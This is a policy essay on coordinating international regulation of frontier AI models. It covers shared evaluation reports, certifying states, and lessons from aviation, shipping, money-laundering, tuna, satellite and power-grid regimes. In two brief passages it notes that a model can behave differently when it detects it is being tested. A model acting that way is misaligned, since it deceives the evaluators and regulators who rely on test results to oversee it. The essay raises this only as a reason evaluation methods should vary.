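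A simpler step would be to standardise the report before the test. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, proposes that every evaluation summary state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested
- what access they had
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- which statistical tests they applied
- which hazards they covered, and the known limits of the work

Christoph asked the international network's members to agree on the minimum contents of a report, which is more achievable than agreement on what counts as safe. A regulator in Canberra could then decide whether a European evaluation met its own requirements, and commission only the missing parts. Evaluators could keep using different methods, which helps to catch tests that models recognise. However, the proposal would not give regulators the raw transcripts, so they would still have to trust the evaluators' account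 of them.

### Equivalence clauses in three American states

A foreign test, however good, has no legal effect unless the law lets a regulator accept it. California, New York and Illinois have taken a step in this direction, but only for US federal rules. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it has violated state law.

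The three states differ in which duties a federal rule can replace:

| State | Duties that an equivalent federal rule can satisfy |
|---|---|
| California | Reporting critical safety incidents |
| New York | Reporting critical safety incidents |
| Illinois | Reporting critical safety incidents, the developer's safety framework, and independent audits |

The state decides whether federal requirements are equivalent to its own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services makes that decision. The comparison is fairly easy for incident reports: a federal deadline of 15 days would match California's normal deadline but would probably not be equivalent in New York, where developers have 72 hours to report.

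Illinois has a harder job because it may have to compare audits. Its officials would need to judge whether a federal auditor had similar independence and access and had examined the same risks. If they designated a weak federal audit, they would give up the outside check that sets the Illinois law apart.

The clauses also help the states in court. Judges sometimes conclude that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress didn't say so, and Morrison Foerster suggests this is less likely when the state law already makes room for federal rules.

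None of the three clauses covers foreign rules, so a developer can't meet its duties in Illinois with an audit done for the EU. Legislators could extend the clauses by adding a few words, but if Illinois kept the same design, a developer that chose the European rule and broke it would have violated Illinois law. State officials would then have to interpret a European rule, perhaps before the European Commission had done so. Illinois could more simply accept the European audit report as evidence and judge it against its own requirements.

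## What would national regulators keep?

If Illinois accepted a European audit as evidence, it would still keep most of a regulator's work. A regime for frontier models has to assign at least six functions: writing the standard, testing models, deciding on release, monitoring models afterwards, punishing developers that break the rules, and acting in an emergency. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of older international bodies, concluded that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it copies. Different bodies can hold these functions, and each of the three designs divides them differently.

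| Task | Replacement | Sector by sector | Opt-in scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Common body | Common body for the chosen sector | The scheme, or private overseers it licenses |
| Testing | Common body or evaluators it appoints | National or common testers, using one method | Evaluators the scheme approves |
| Deciding on release | Common body | Common body for some products, national regulators for the rest | National regulators, if their law requires a decision |
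| Monitoring | Common body, with national help | National regulators, sharing warnings | The scheme for its members, national regulators for everyone |
| Punishing | Common body | National regulators | The scheme can expel a member; only governments can fine |
| Acting in an emergency | Common body, except on national security | National regulators first, then a common review | National regulators |

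Governments are least willing to give up the power to act in an emergency. Even in the EU, where the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, member states keep control of national security. China and the EU also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the US regulator that had certified it. But a government that keeps its emergency powers and gives up testing will depend on others to tell it when to use those powers.

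### Certifying states instead of developers

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a regime in which national regulators would keep nearly all the direct contact with developers. An international body would check the regulators. The plan, which they call jurisdictional certification, would work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to maintain them, with advice from companies and national regulators.
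2. Each member state writes the standards into its own law and licenses its own developers.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it. Individual developers and models get no international certificate.
5. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

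The licences could cover companies, individual models and data centres. The paper's example thresholds are 10^24 operations for models, a tenth of the EU's figure, and about 1,000 high-end chips for data centres. A data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. These reports would give the national regulator a second source of information if a developer did not disclose its training.

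In the hospital example, Country A's institute would test the model and Country A would decide whether to license it. IAIO auditors might ask how the institute ran its 50 attempts and whether Country A had ever punished a developer for skipping a test, but they wouldn't need the model. Trade secrets would stay in the country, which makes the plan easier for the United States or China to accept than international inspection of their laboratories. But the auditors would learn less than international inspectors would, and a regulator that wanted to protect its country's developers could hide a great deal from them.

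A small state might have no institute. Trager and colleagues would let such a state ask the IAIO to monitor its developers directly, while its own government kept the power to punish them.

The import ban would enforce the standard. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work. They also suggest a stronger version, in which the IAIO would certify a state only after it had passed the import ban into law. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them, but under this version a government would have to change its own law to avoid imposing them. If one large market left, however, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

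The plan assumed that the countries with leading AI companies would regulate first. The United States still has no federal law of this kind, so it would fail the audit. Other members would then have to ban most of the world's best models, which very few governments would do. The IAIO would also struggle to trace products. A customs officer can see where a ship came from, but much of today's software contains AI-written code, and nobody can tell from the finished product which model wrote it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods, and expect export controls to adapt.

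### Aviation safety audits

The plan borrows from three existing regimes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that all three monitor states' regulations and some also check whether states enforce them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each government oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. It publishes the results and can flag a "significant safety concern". ICAO can't ground an aircraft, so any penalty comes from other governments. The American regulator, the FAA, runs its own assessments against ICAO's standards and can restrict a country's airlines. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in 2023.

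The audits can also lead to help for the country audited. After ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and the country resolved the problem. An AI regime would need similar support, because many governments would fail a first audit for lack of staff.

Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft, radar and training account for much of the improvement, and the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

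### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Every merchant ship sails under some country's flag, and that country is responsible for its safety. Owners can usually choose the country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, though few of the owners are based there. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. A register earns fees from each ship and may lose them if it is strict, while the crew and the coasts the ship passes bear most of the danger.

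In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and members can ban a ship after repeated detentions. The members also rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain their ships, and they inspect ships from badly ranked flags more often.

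Ships registered under a lax flag therefore spend longer in port, which has given the large registers a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list, though Panama dropped to the grey list in 2023. The economist Pierre Cariou and two colleagues studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found roughly 60% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may reflect owners tidying up their ships before inspections they expected.

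Inspections work only on ships that come to port. Many of the old tankers that now carry sanctioned Russian oil use small registers with weak oversight, and some claim the flag of a country that has never registered them. These tankers mostly avoid European ports.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, audits the flag states themselves. Like ICAO, it has no power to punish, but Trager and colleagues point out that other countries may delay, detain or refuse ships from a state that fails. Port inspections therefore let other countries check the certificates that flag states issue.

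To stop AI developers from choosing the most lenient country, members could let any country test a model on sale there, even if its home regulator has certified it, much as ports inspect foreign ships. Country C might rerun the hospital test on the version its own hospitals use. If it counted 35 break-ins where Country A had reported 19, it could suspend the model and tell the other members. Over time, members could rank regulators by how often such checks contradicted their results.

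Inspectors could examine less of an AI model than of a ship, because a customer's connection to the model shows them its answers but not what happens inside the developer's data centre. A model that anyone can download can reach users without passing through a point where regulators could inspect it, much as a tanker that never docks avoids port inspection.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, has no treaty and can't fine anyone. It publishes 40 recommendations on preventing money laundering, and teams from other countries assess whether each government follows them. Assessors also rate 11 outcomes, such as whether a country investigates and convicts launderers, because a government can pass a good law and then ignore it.

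Countries with serious weaknesses that promise to fix them go on the FATF's "grey list". The worst go on the "black list", where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in 2022. Foreign banks do much of the enforcing by checking customers from listed countries more closely or refusing them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

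According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the anti-money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They caution that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so laws may have improved more than outcomes. An AI audit that counted only statutes would have the same weakness.

Criminals can also switch to cash networks or cryptocurrency when banks become strict. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, argues that the regime survives this only because countries built ways to coordinate, including the mutual evaluations and a network of national financial intelligence units. AI users could switch models even more easily. If a developer in Country A closed a hacker's account, the hacker could open another with a developer in Country B the same afternoon, unless the two countries shared warnings.

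Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that aviation and shipping combine standards, audits and accident investigation, but conclude that AI governance can't simply copy them. The audits depend on mature standards for aircraft and ships, and AI evaluation has few mature standards so far. For now, an IAIO could usefully audit whether a regulator has competent staff, access to models and the power to stop a release, but it would be much less able to judge whether the regulator's verdicts were right.

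### Altman's forum

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed another way to put pressure on states. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wrote in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026 that a US-led forum should set standards and analyse risks, then make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

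OpenAI proposed a milder plan on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that national governments would decide whether to adopt the standards, which would not be licences or approval requirements. The standards would cover how to measure progress in automated AI research, when a human must review it, and how to classify incidents.

| | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Altman, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
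|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A new international organisation | A forum led by the United States | The US testing centre CAISI, with other institutes and industry bodies |
| What it certifies | States | States, companies and standards | Nothing; it writes technical standards |
| Pressure to comply | Loss of trade with members | Loss of access to frontier models and markets | None |

Governments and companies have described the forum differently. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that China would be a member. After the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of "different democratic countries" working together. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates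 financial regulators but can't bind them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). This position is compatible with OpenAI's September plan but hard to reconcile with a forum that certifies countries.

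Jurisdictional certification and Altman's forum put pressure on different countries. Under jurisdictional certification, any country with customers can refuse to buy, so buyers as a group have some power over the states where developers are based. Under Altman's forum, the countries that hold the models can refuse to supply them. Kenya, for example, would have a strong reason to follow the forum's rules but couldn't withhold anything the United States needs. Altman wrote that the forum could restrain AI companies too, but he left open how it would enforce its rules on them.

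### The models that went dark in June 2026

The US export control directive against Anthropic came less than three weeks before Altman's article. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

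The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order was most likely based on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretched rules on transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

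Outside testing did not protect customers from losing access. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. The company believed the order to suspend access was based on a narrow way around those safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and it cannot be checked because the US government has stayed silent. A British hospital using Fable would have lost access even though Britain's AISI had helped test it.

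Fortune (2026) reports that the US government let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch".

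Supporters of a forum could answer that the United States already has this power, and that a forum might at least regulate it. Members could promise to give reasons, show their evidence to the other institutes and treat allied users like their own. It is doubtful that Washington would keep such a promise in a crisis. Altman told the G7 that OpenAI recognised other democracies' sovereignty but, as an American company, would be governed by US law, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Jurisdictional certification wouldn't solve the problem either. Trager and colleagues expect that a state could pass its audit and still be refused chips or models.

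Countries that buy models therefore need an alternative supplier whichever regime they join. *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron warned that American companies could lose value if they cut off access "like a light switch", and said that France would spend more on its own AI industry. Hospitals could take a cheaper precaution by keeping a downloaded open-weight model in reserve. The US government couldn't switch that model off, but nobody else could do so either if it proved dangerous.

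### When one country says no

Suppose five countries, A to E, share a standard that covers hacking, weapons and loss of control. A model passes the hospital test if it breaks in on at most 5 of 50 attempts. A new model breaks in on 3, meets the other requirements, and goes on sale in all five countries.

Country C then runs its own study. Of 1,000 voters who discuss a coming referendum with the model, 9% change sides, compared with 2% of another 1,000 who read a leaflet. Although the standard doesn't cover manipulation, Country C bans the model two months before the vote.

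**If the standard is a floor**, every country must apply the shared requirements but may add its own, so the ban is allowed. Trager and colleagues treat their global standard this way and expect some groups of countries to go further. Country C can respond to its own evidence, but passing the shared test no longer guarantees the developer access to all five markets. If the other four countries each added a hazard, the developer would face five local tests as well as the shared one. A government could also invent a risk to protect a local company.

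If the standard is a ceiling, Country C has to allow the model back on its market and persuade the other countries to amend the standard. This gives the developer certainty but leaves Country C's voters exposed to the risk until the amendment passes.

How far a ceiling reaches depends on whether leaving a hazard out of the standard is meant to let members make their own rules on it. If so, Country C could ban the model for manipulation, but it couldn't tighten the hacking limit from 5 to 2. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes this approach to US states. Federal law would override state rules only on specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts would resolve any doubt in the states' favour.

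In aviation, states may set stricter rules for their own airlines but must generally recognise foreign certificates that meet ICAO's minimum. China's aviation law includes the same duty. Under a similar rule for AI models, Country C could hold its own developers to a higher standard but would have to admit foreign models that met the shared one.

A disagreement about limits is easier to settle than one about hazards, because each country can apply its own limit to a shared result. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes software to do this. The software wouldn't help Country C with manipulation, because the shared test produced no evidence about that hazard.

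An emergency opt-out would let Country C act at once without leaving the regime. Similarly, in 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport in Egypt after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed. Britain made the decision alone, and both it and Egypt stayed in ICAO. For AI, members could require Country C to notify the others the same day, hand over its data and lift the ban after 90 days unless it could justify an extension. Country A's institute might meanwhile repeat the study. If only 3% of its voters changed sides, the problem could be specific to Country C's language or referendum, and a local ban would be enough. If 8% did, the members would have good reason to add manipulation to the standard.

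Temporary bans can last a long time. The EU approved a genetically modified maize, MON 810, for cultivation in 1998, and Austria banned it the next year under a clause for new safety concerns. The EU's food safety authority found that the evidence didn't justify the ban, but the ban stayed in force unless the other governments acted against it, and in 2009 they refused to. In 2015 the EU let members ban such crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and 17 of the 28 soon did so across their whole territory. An AI opt-out that expired by default would make Country C produce better evidence or give up the ban.

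## What do fisheries, radio spectrum and electricity grids teach?

A national opt-out does the most damage when one country's choice uses up something that the others rely on. If Country C lets its boats catch too many tuna, boats from Countries A and B will find fewer. Governments have jointly managed fish, radio frequencies and power grids for decades, and writers on AI governance often borrow from these arrangements. How well they apply to AI safety depends partly on whether it can also be used up.

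### Is AI safety a shared resource?

Economists call something a common-pool resource when it is hard to keep people from using it and what one person takes is no longer available to others. Tuna on the high seas meet both conditions. A cinema seat can hold only one person at a time, but the cinema can easily keep out anyone without a ticket. Any ship can use the light from a lighthouse, but doing so leaves just as much for other ships.

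The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will ruin a resource they hold in common. His example was a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 of damage to the grass, spread evenly across the ten herds. The owner gains 10 and loses 2, so adding the cow makes sense. But if all ten herders add one, each gains 10 and loses 20. Hardin concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this.

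Public trust in AI resembles the pasture in one respect. If one developer's model caused a disaster, people would probably trust the other developers less. Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, although no German reactor had failed. But ordinary use doesn't deplete trust and may build it, as it has with air travel. And if trust is undeserved, losing it might make people safer.

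Evaluators are scarce, and one who spends a month on one model can't spend that month on another. Their time is easy to ration, though, because an institute can turn a developer away. The supply of trained evaluators is harder to protect because developers hire them away from governments, so each government has some reason to let others do the training. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes a related point in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, that copying a benchmark takes nothing away from anyone, but maintaining and documenting it uses up people's time.

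The closest match in AI is the safety margin, the time and care that stand between a dangerous ability and its misuse. Suppose six developers are close to a model that can break into most hospital networks, and hospitals need six months to repair the flaws. If every developer waits, the hospitals get those six months. The first developer to release early wins customers but ends the delay for everyone, because a careful developer can't keep a share of it for itself.

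Even this comparison is imperfect. Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of tuna are left, but nobody can do the same for the safety margin. Herders who ruin their pasture go hungry, whereas an attack on a hospital mostly harms its patients, so developers have less reason to restrain themselves. Many AI failures also use up nothing that other countries need. If prescription software confuses doses in French, for example, hospitals in Tokyo are no worse off. The commons argument therefore supports common rules on racing and on dangers that cross borders much more strongly than it supports a common rule on everything an evaluator might test.

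### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, objected that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. Communities have managed shared land, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more, and the official kept half of each fine.

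Ostrom compared many such cases and drew out eight features that lasting arrangements tend to share. Four of them matter most for an international regime:

- clear membership, so that everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it
- monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answer to them
- graduated penalties, which start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence
- nested levels, in which local bodies handle local matters within larger ones

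Ostrom's eight design principles are patterns in the cases she studied, and they don't guarantee success. One of them would be hard to copy for AI. Ostrom found that most people affected by the rules could help to change them, but frontier models may affect nearly everyone, while only a few companies and governments would take part in setting the standard.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Governments use regional bodies to manage fish that cross borders. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has 55 members and covers bluefin. A single bluefin can sell for as much as a car.

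ICCAT keeps a record of the vessels 20 metres or longer that members have authorised to fish in its waters. It also keeps a blacklist of vessels involved in illegal fishing, and members should refuse to let them land or resupply. A separate document accompanies each bluefin catch from boat to buyer.

The members set a total catch limit on the advice of their scientists and divide it into national quotas. A member that objects in time is not bound by the decision. After the 2014 meeting, Turkey used this right to reject its share of the bluefin quota and set a larger one for itself.

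Each country polices the vessels that fly its own flag. Other members can inspect the fish in port, much as European ports check foreign ships. Under a joint scheme, they can also board vessels that fish for bluefin tuna. A committee reviews every member's record once a year.

Trade restrictions have been the strongest tool against outsiders. In 1996 the members agreed to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, which let boats that ignored the limits register under their flags. Panama joined ICCAT two years later, and the members then lifted its ban. In 2025 they admitted Panama to the bluefin fishery as one of several new entrants, according to the fishing industry association Europêche.

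For a long time none of this protected the fish. CITES, the treaty body that regulates trade in endangered species, records that ICCAT's members agreed in 1994 to cap eastern bluefin catches and then to cut them by 25% by the end of 1998. In 2007 the legal limit was about 29,500 tonnes, but boats caught up to 60,000, according to a review that ICCAT itself commissioned. Pick-upau's *Collapsing Fishery Gets Tuna Commission a Blast from Own Review* (2008), a reposted statement from the conservation group WWF, reports that the reviewers called the fishery's management "an international disgrace". The reviewers wanted ICCAT to suspend fishing until its members could control and report their catches.

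The members did not suspend it. That November they set a limit for 2009 almost 50% above the level scientists had recommended, according to the conservation union IUCN (2008), which singled out the EU for blame. A year later they finally made deep cuts, at a time when Monaco was proposing a worldwide ban on trade in bluefin. The limits for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean then moved as follows:

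| Year | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 |
| 2009 | 22,000 |
| 2011 | 12,900 |
| 2018 | 28,200 |
| 2023 | 40,570 |
| 2026 | 48,403 |

The *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar, 2016) found that ICCAT had "redressed the situation", both for the stock and for the conduct of the fishery. Several things changed at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly what saved the bluefin. The lower limits, the catch documents, the threat of a trade ban and some good breeding years probably all contributed.

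Comparing bluefin with ICCAT's other fish is more informative. The second review found that the same members had failed to manage bigeye tuna and marlin effectively. It also found that they lacked proper monitoring at sea for most stocks, though not for eastern bluefin, and that they put off decisions until everyone agreed, although their rules allowed a vote. The stock with the best monitoring recovered, while some of the others did not. Bluefin had also attracted far more public attention, which may explain both the monitoring and the recovery.

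In 2022 ICCAT's members adopted a management procedure for bluefin. SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* explains that such a procedure sets in advance the catch level for a given stock size, which avoids long debates when a stock is in trouble. The members still had to bargain, and ICCAT (2025) reports that they agreed on the limits for 2026 to 2028 only after "long and intense discussions", which also covered how to divide the quota.

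The members also still interpret the rules differently. The United States plans to count only commercial catches against its quota for western bluefin and to report recreational catches separately. The European Union objects that scientists calculated the limit from all the fish that die, including those caught for sport.

### Radio frequencies and satellite orbits

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same area can interfere with each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, prevents this with its Master International Frequency Register, which records who uses which frequencies and orbits. Unlike an overfished tuna stock, a frequency is fully usable again as soon as the interference stops.

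A company has to apply to the register through its government, which publishes the plan, negotiates with countries whose satellites might suffer interference, notifies the ITU and then gets an entry. The system is broadly first come, first served, so a later applicant has to work around an earlier one. Governments revise the underlying treaty, the Radio Regulations, at a world conference every three or four years.

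The ITU can't fine anyone. National regulators license the operators, and the ITU's main power is over the register. In 2010 it called on Iran to stop jamming foreign satellite broadcasts, but the jamming continued. Most countries comply anyway, because an operator that ignored the register would usually suffer interference too.

The register had a different weakness, because an early filing was valuable even if nobody meant to launch anything. Engineers came to call satellites that existed only in filings "paper satellites". In the late 1980s the small Pacific kingdom of Tonga applied for 16 orbital positions, kept about six after other countries objected, and offered some for rent.

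The problem returned with constellations, groups of many satellites in low orbits. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, a presentation by an ITU official (Zhang, 2022), explains that one satellite was enough to bring an entire filing into use, even if the filing listed thousands. A proposal to the 2019 world conference, published by the ITU, warned of a "resurgence of paper satellite networks".

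The conference responded with deadlines. Operators in the busiest frequency bands must have 10% of a constellation in orbit within two years, half within five and all of it within seven, according to *Post-Deployment Regulation for Satellite Constellations* (2023). The seven years start when the period for bringing the system into use ends. Governments have 30 days after each deadline to report how many satellites are in orbit.

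An operator that falls behind keeps an entry in proportion to the number of satellites it has launched. For example, an operator planning 4,000 satellites needs 400 in orbit at the first deadline. If it has only 150, the ITU cuts its entry to ten times that number, or 1,500. At the second deadline the entry can be at most twice the number in orbit, and at the last the two numbers must match.

It is too early to say how well this works, since many of the deadlines fall in the 2030s. It has not stopped speculative filings. In 2021 Rwanda filed for constellations totalling more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number that all countries combined had launched since 1957.

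### The North American power grid

After a large blackout in 1965, American and Canadian power companies set up a council to write voluntary rules for running their connected grids. First and Faugust (2025), two lawyers at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that the system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. In 1997 an expert panel advised the council to seek binding powers, and by 1999 the council and most of the industry had agreed on the text of a law. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

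On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. Power moved to other lines, which sagged under the extra load and touched more trees. The local control room lacked tools that might have shown what was failing, and its staff lacked the training to respond. The blackout spread to Ontario and eight US states and cut power to about 50 million people. *After the Blackout* (2015), a report by Canada's Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference, puts the cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

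Investigators found that companies had contributed directly to the blackout by breaking the voluntary rules. In 2005 Congress passed the industry's text almost word for word. The council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a self-regulatory organisation under FERC's supervision, and its first 83 binding standards took effect in 2007.

NERC keeps a register of the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, listed by what they do. Size thresholds, such as those for generators, decide most cases, but NERC can also register a company of any size if it matters to the grid's reliability. The register long held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, and it grew to more than 1,800 when FERC pushed NERC to include more wind and solar operators. Companies have appealed against registration only about 35 times since 2007.

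Industry experts draft the standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. Six regional bodies audit the companies, NERC checks the regional bodies, and FERC reviews the penalties, which can reach nearly $1.6 million a day per violation. This arrangement is close to the nested levels that Ostrom described.

The graduated penalties took longer. At first NERC and the regional bodies documented every violation with the same rigour, however trivial. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the cases piled up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC 564 old cases in one batch. The proposed penalty was zero in 541 of them, and the fines in the rest totalled $91,000. FERC then encouraged NERC to treat small violations more like parking tickets. But FERC still wants a record of them, and in 2022 it refused to let NERC stop reporting minor violations that companies had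 logged themselves.

FERC has no authority in Canada, where the provinces regulate most electricity, so each province decides how NERC's standards become law. British Columbia's regulator must adopt them unless it finds them contrary to the public interest, and Alberta's can also reject a standard that is technically deficient, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Canada's Electric Reliability Framework*. By 2015 Quebec had adopted only 43 standards, while about 105 were in force in the United States. The standards are now binding in eight provinces, sometimes in modified form, and provincial regulators have the final say on enforcement in most of those provinces.

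The energy ministers wrote in 2015 that no blackout as large as the one in 2003 had happened since, but warned that weather and other outside factors make reliability hard to measure. Binding rules protect only against the dangers they cover. After a cold spell in 2011, officials advised power plants in Texas to prepare for freezing weather but didn't require it. In February 2021 a winter storm there froze power plants and gas supplies, operators cut power to millions of homes, and the state counted 246 deaths. Binding cold-weather standards followed the storm.

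In January 2026 another severe storm, Fern, put the system under similar strain. About a million people lost power when ice brought down local lines, but grid operators never had to cut customers off deliberately. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) credits years of winter preparation. Robb runs NERC, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also called the storm a near miss.

NERC is still extending the register to cover new kinds of user, including AI companies. Data centres can drop off the grid within seconds, which upsets the balance between supply and demand. Two such drops in 2025 each exceeded 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC set up a task force on such customers in August 2024 and proposed a new category for the register in 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December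 2026 as the target for adopting a first binding standard, more than two years after the task force was set up.

### What carries over to AI

The tuna, satellite and power regimes are reasonably well documented. Applying their lessons to AI relies on analogy, which is stronger for some measures than for others.

Of the practices in these fields, outside checks on what members report seem to transfer best to AI. ICCAT's limits had little effect while boats could misreport their catch, and people noticed the fraud partly because farms, ports and foreign buyers kept their own records of the fish. Training a model also leaves traces, such as chip purchases and electricity use, but evaluators would still need access to the model to check a developer's claims about what it can do.

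Countries could also copy the management procedure and agree what a test result will trigger before any model is tested. For example, they should set the hospital test's limit of 5 break-ins out of 50 before anyone knows whose model scored 9. ICCAT's experience suggests that they would still argue about how to read the rule. The results would also be less reliable than tuna counts, because a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

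Lessons from the ITU's register need more care, because AI developers would have the opposite incentive. A satellite filing gives its owner a right, so companies file for more than they need. Registering a frontier model would mostly bring duties, so a developer would be tempted to register too little or too late. That could change if hospitals and banks could buy only registered models. Developers might then register models early to hold a place in the market, and it would become useful to set a deadline for filing test results and remove entries that missed it.

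NERC's power to register any company that matters, whatever its size, would suit AI well. A registry with the same power could add a model trained so efficiently that it fell below every threshold. Officials would have to give reasons and hear appeals, but NERC has had only about 35 appeals, so this may not be a heavy burden.

The Canadian arrangement shows how a country can use a standard that it doesn't control. A law could require the regulator to adopt the common AI standard unless it found a good reason not to, so agreement would be the default but the final decision would stay at home. The provinces had a strong practical reason to accept a shared grid standard, because their lines connect to the American grid and a fault in Ohio can cause a blackout in Toronto. Countries that buy AI models from the same few developers are less directly exposed to one another, and their governments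 may feel less urgency. Quebec's slow start suggests that adoption would be uneven even among countries with good reasons to adopt the standard.

Graduated penalties would suit late reports and incomplete files. They would be a poor response to a single failure that could kill thousands of people, because they assume that an offender can learn from a small penalty before doing serious harm. The 2003 blackout began with an ordinary problem, untrimmed trees. An AI regime would therefore need the power to stop a developer at the first serious sign of danger, a power that Ostrom's villages could mostly do without. It would also need reports of near misses, including minor ones, for the same reason that FERC requires them.

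Frontier developers are easier to monitor because there are so few of them. NERC supervises more than 1,800 companies, while a handful of developers build most of the leading models, so evaluators could know each of them well. Having so few developers also makes punishment harder. ICCAT can blacklist one boat without closing the fishery, but a country that banned a leading developer would give up a large share of the best models. A small group can also agree among themselves more easily, whether to slow down or to resist the rules.

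Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in the older regimes. The ITU publishes satellite filings, and tuna quotas contain nothing that would help someone build a weapon. The grid is the closest parallel. FERC expects NERC to publish violations except when the details could endanger the system, so the public sees most of the record and FERC sees all of it. An AI regime could divide its findings in the same way within one country, but rival countries have no common regulator to hold the secret part.

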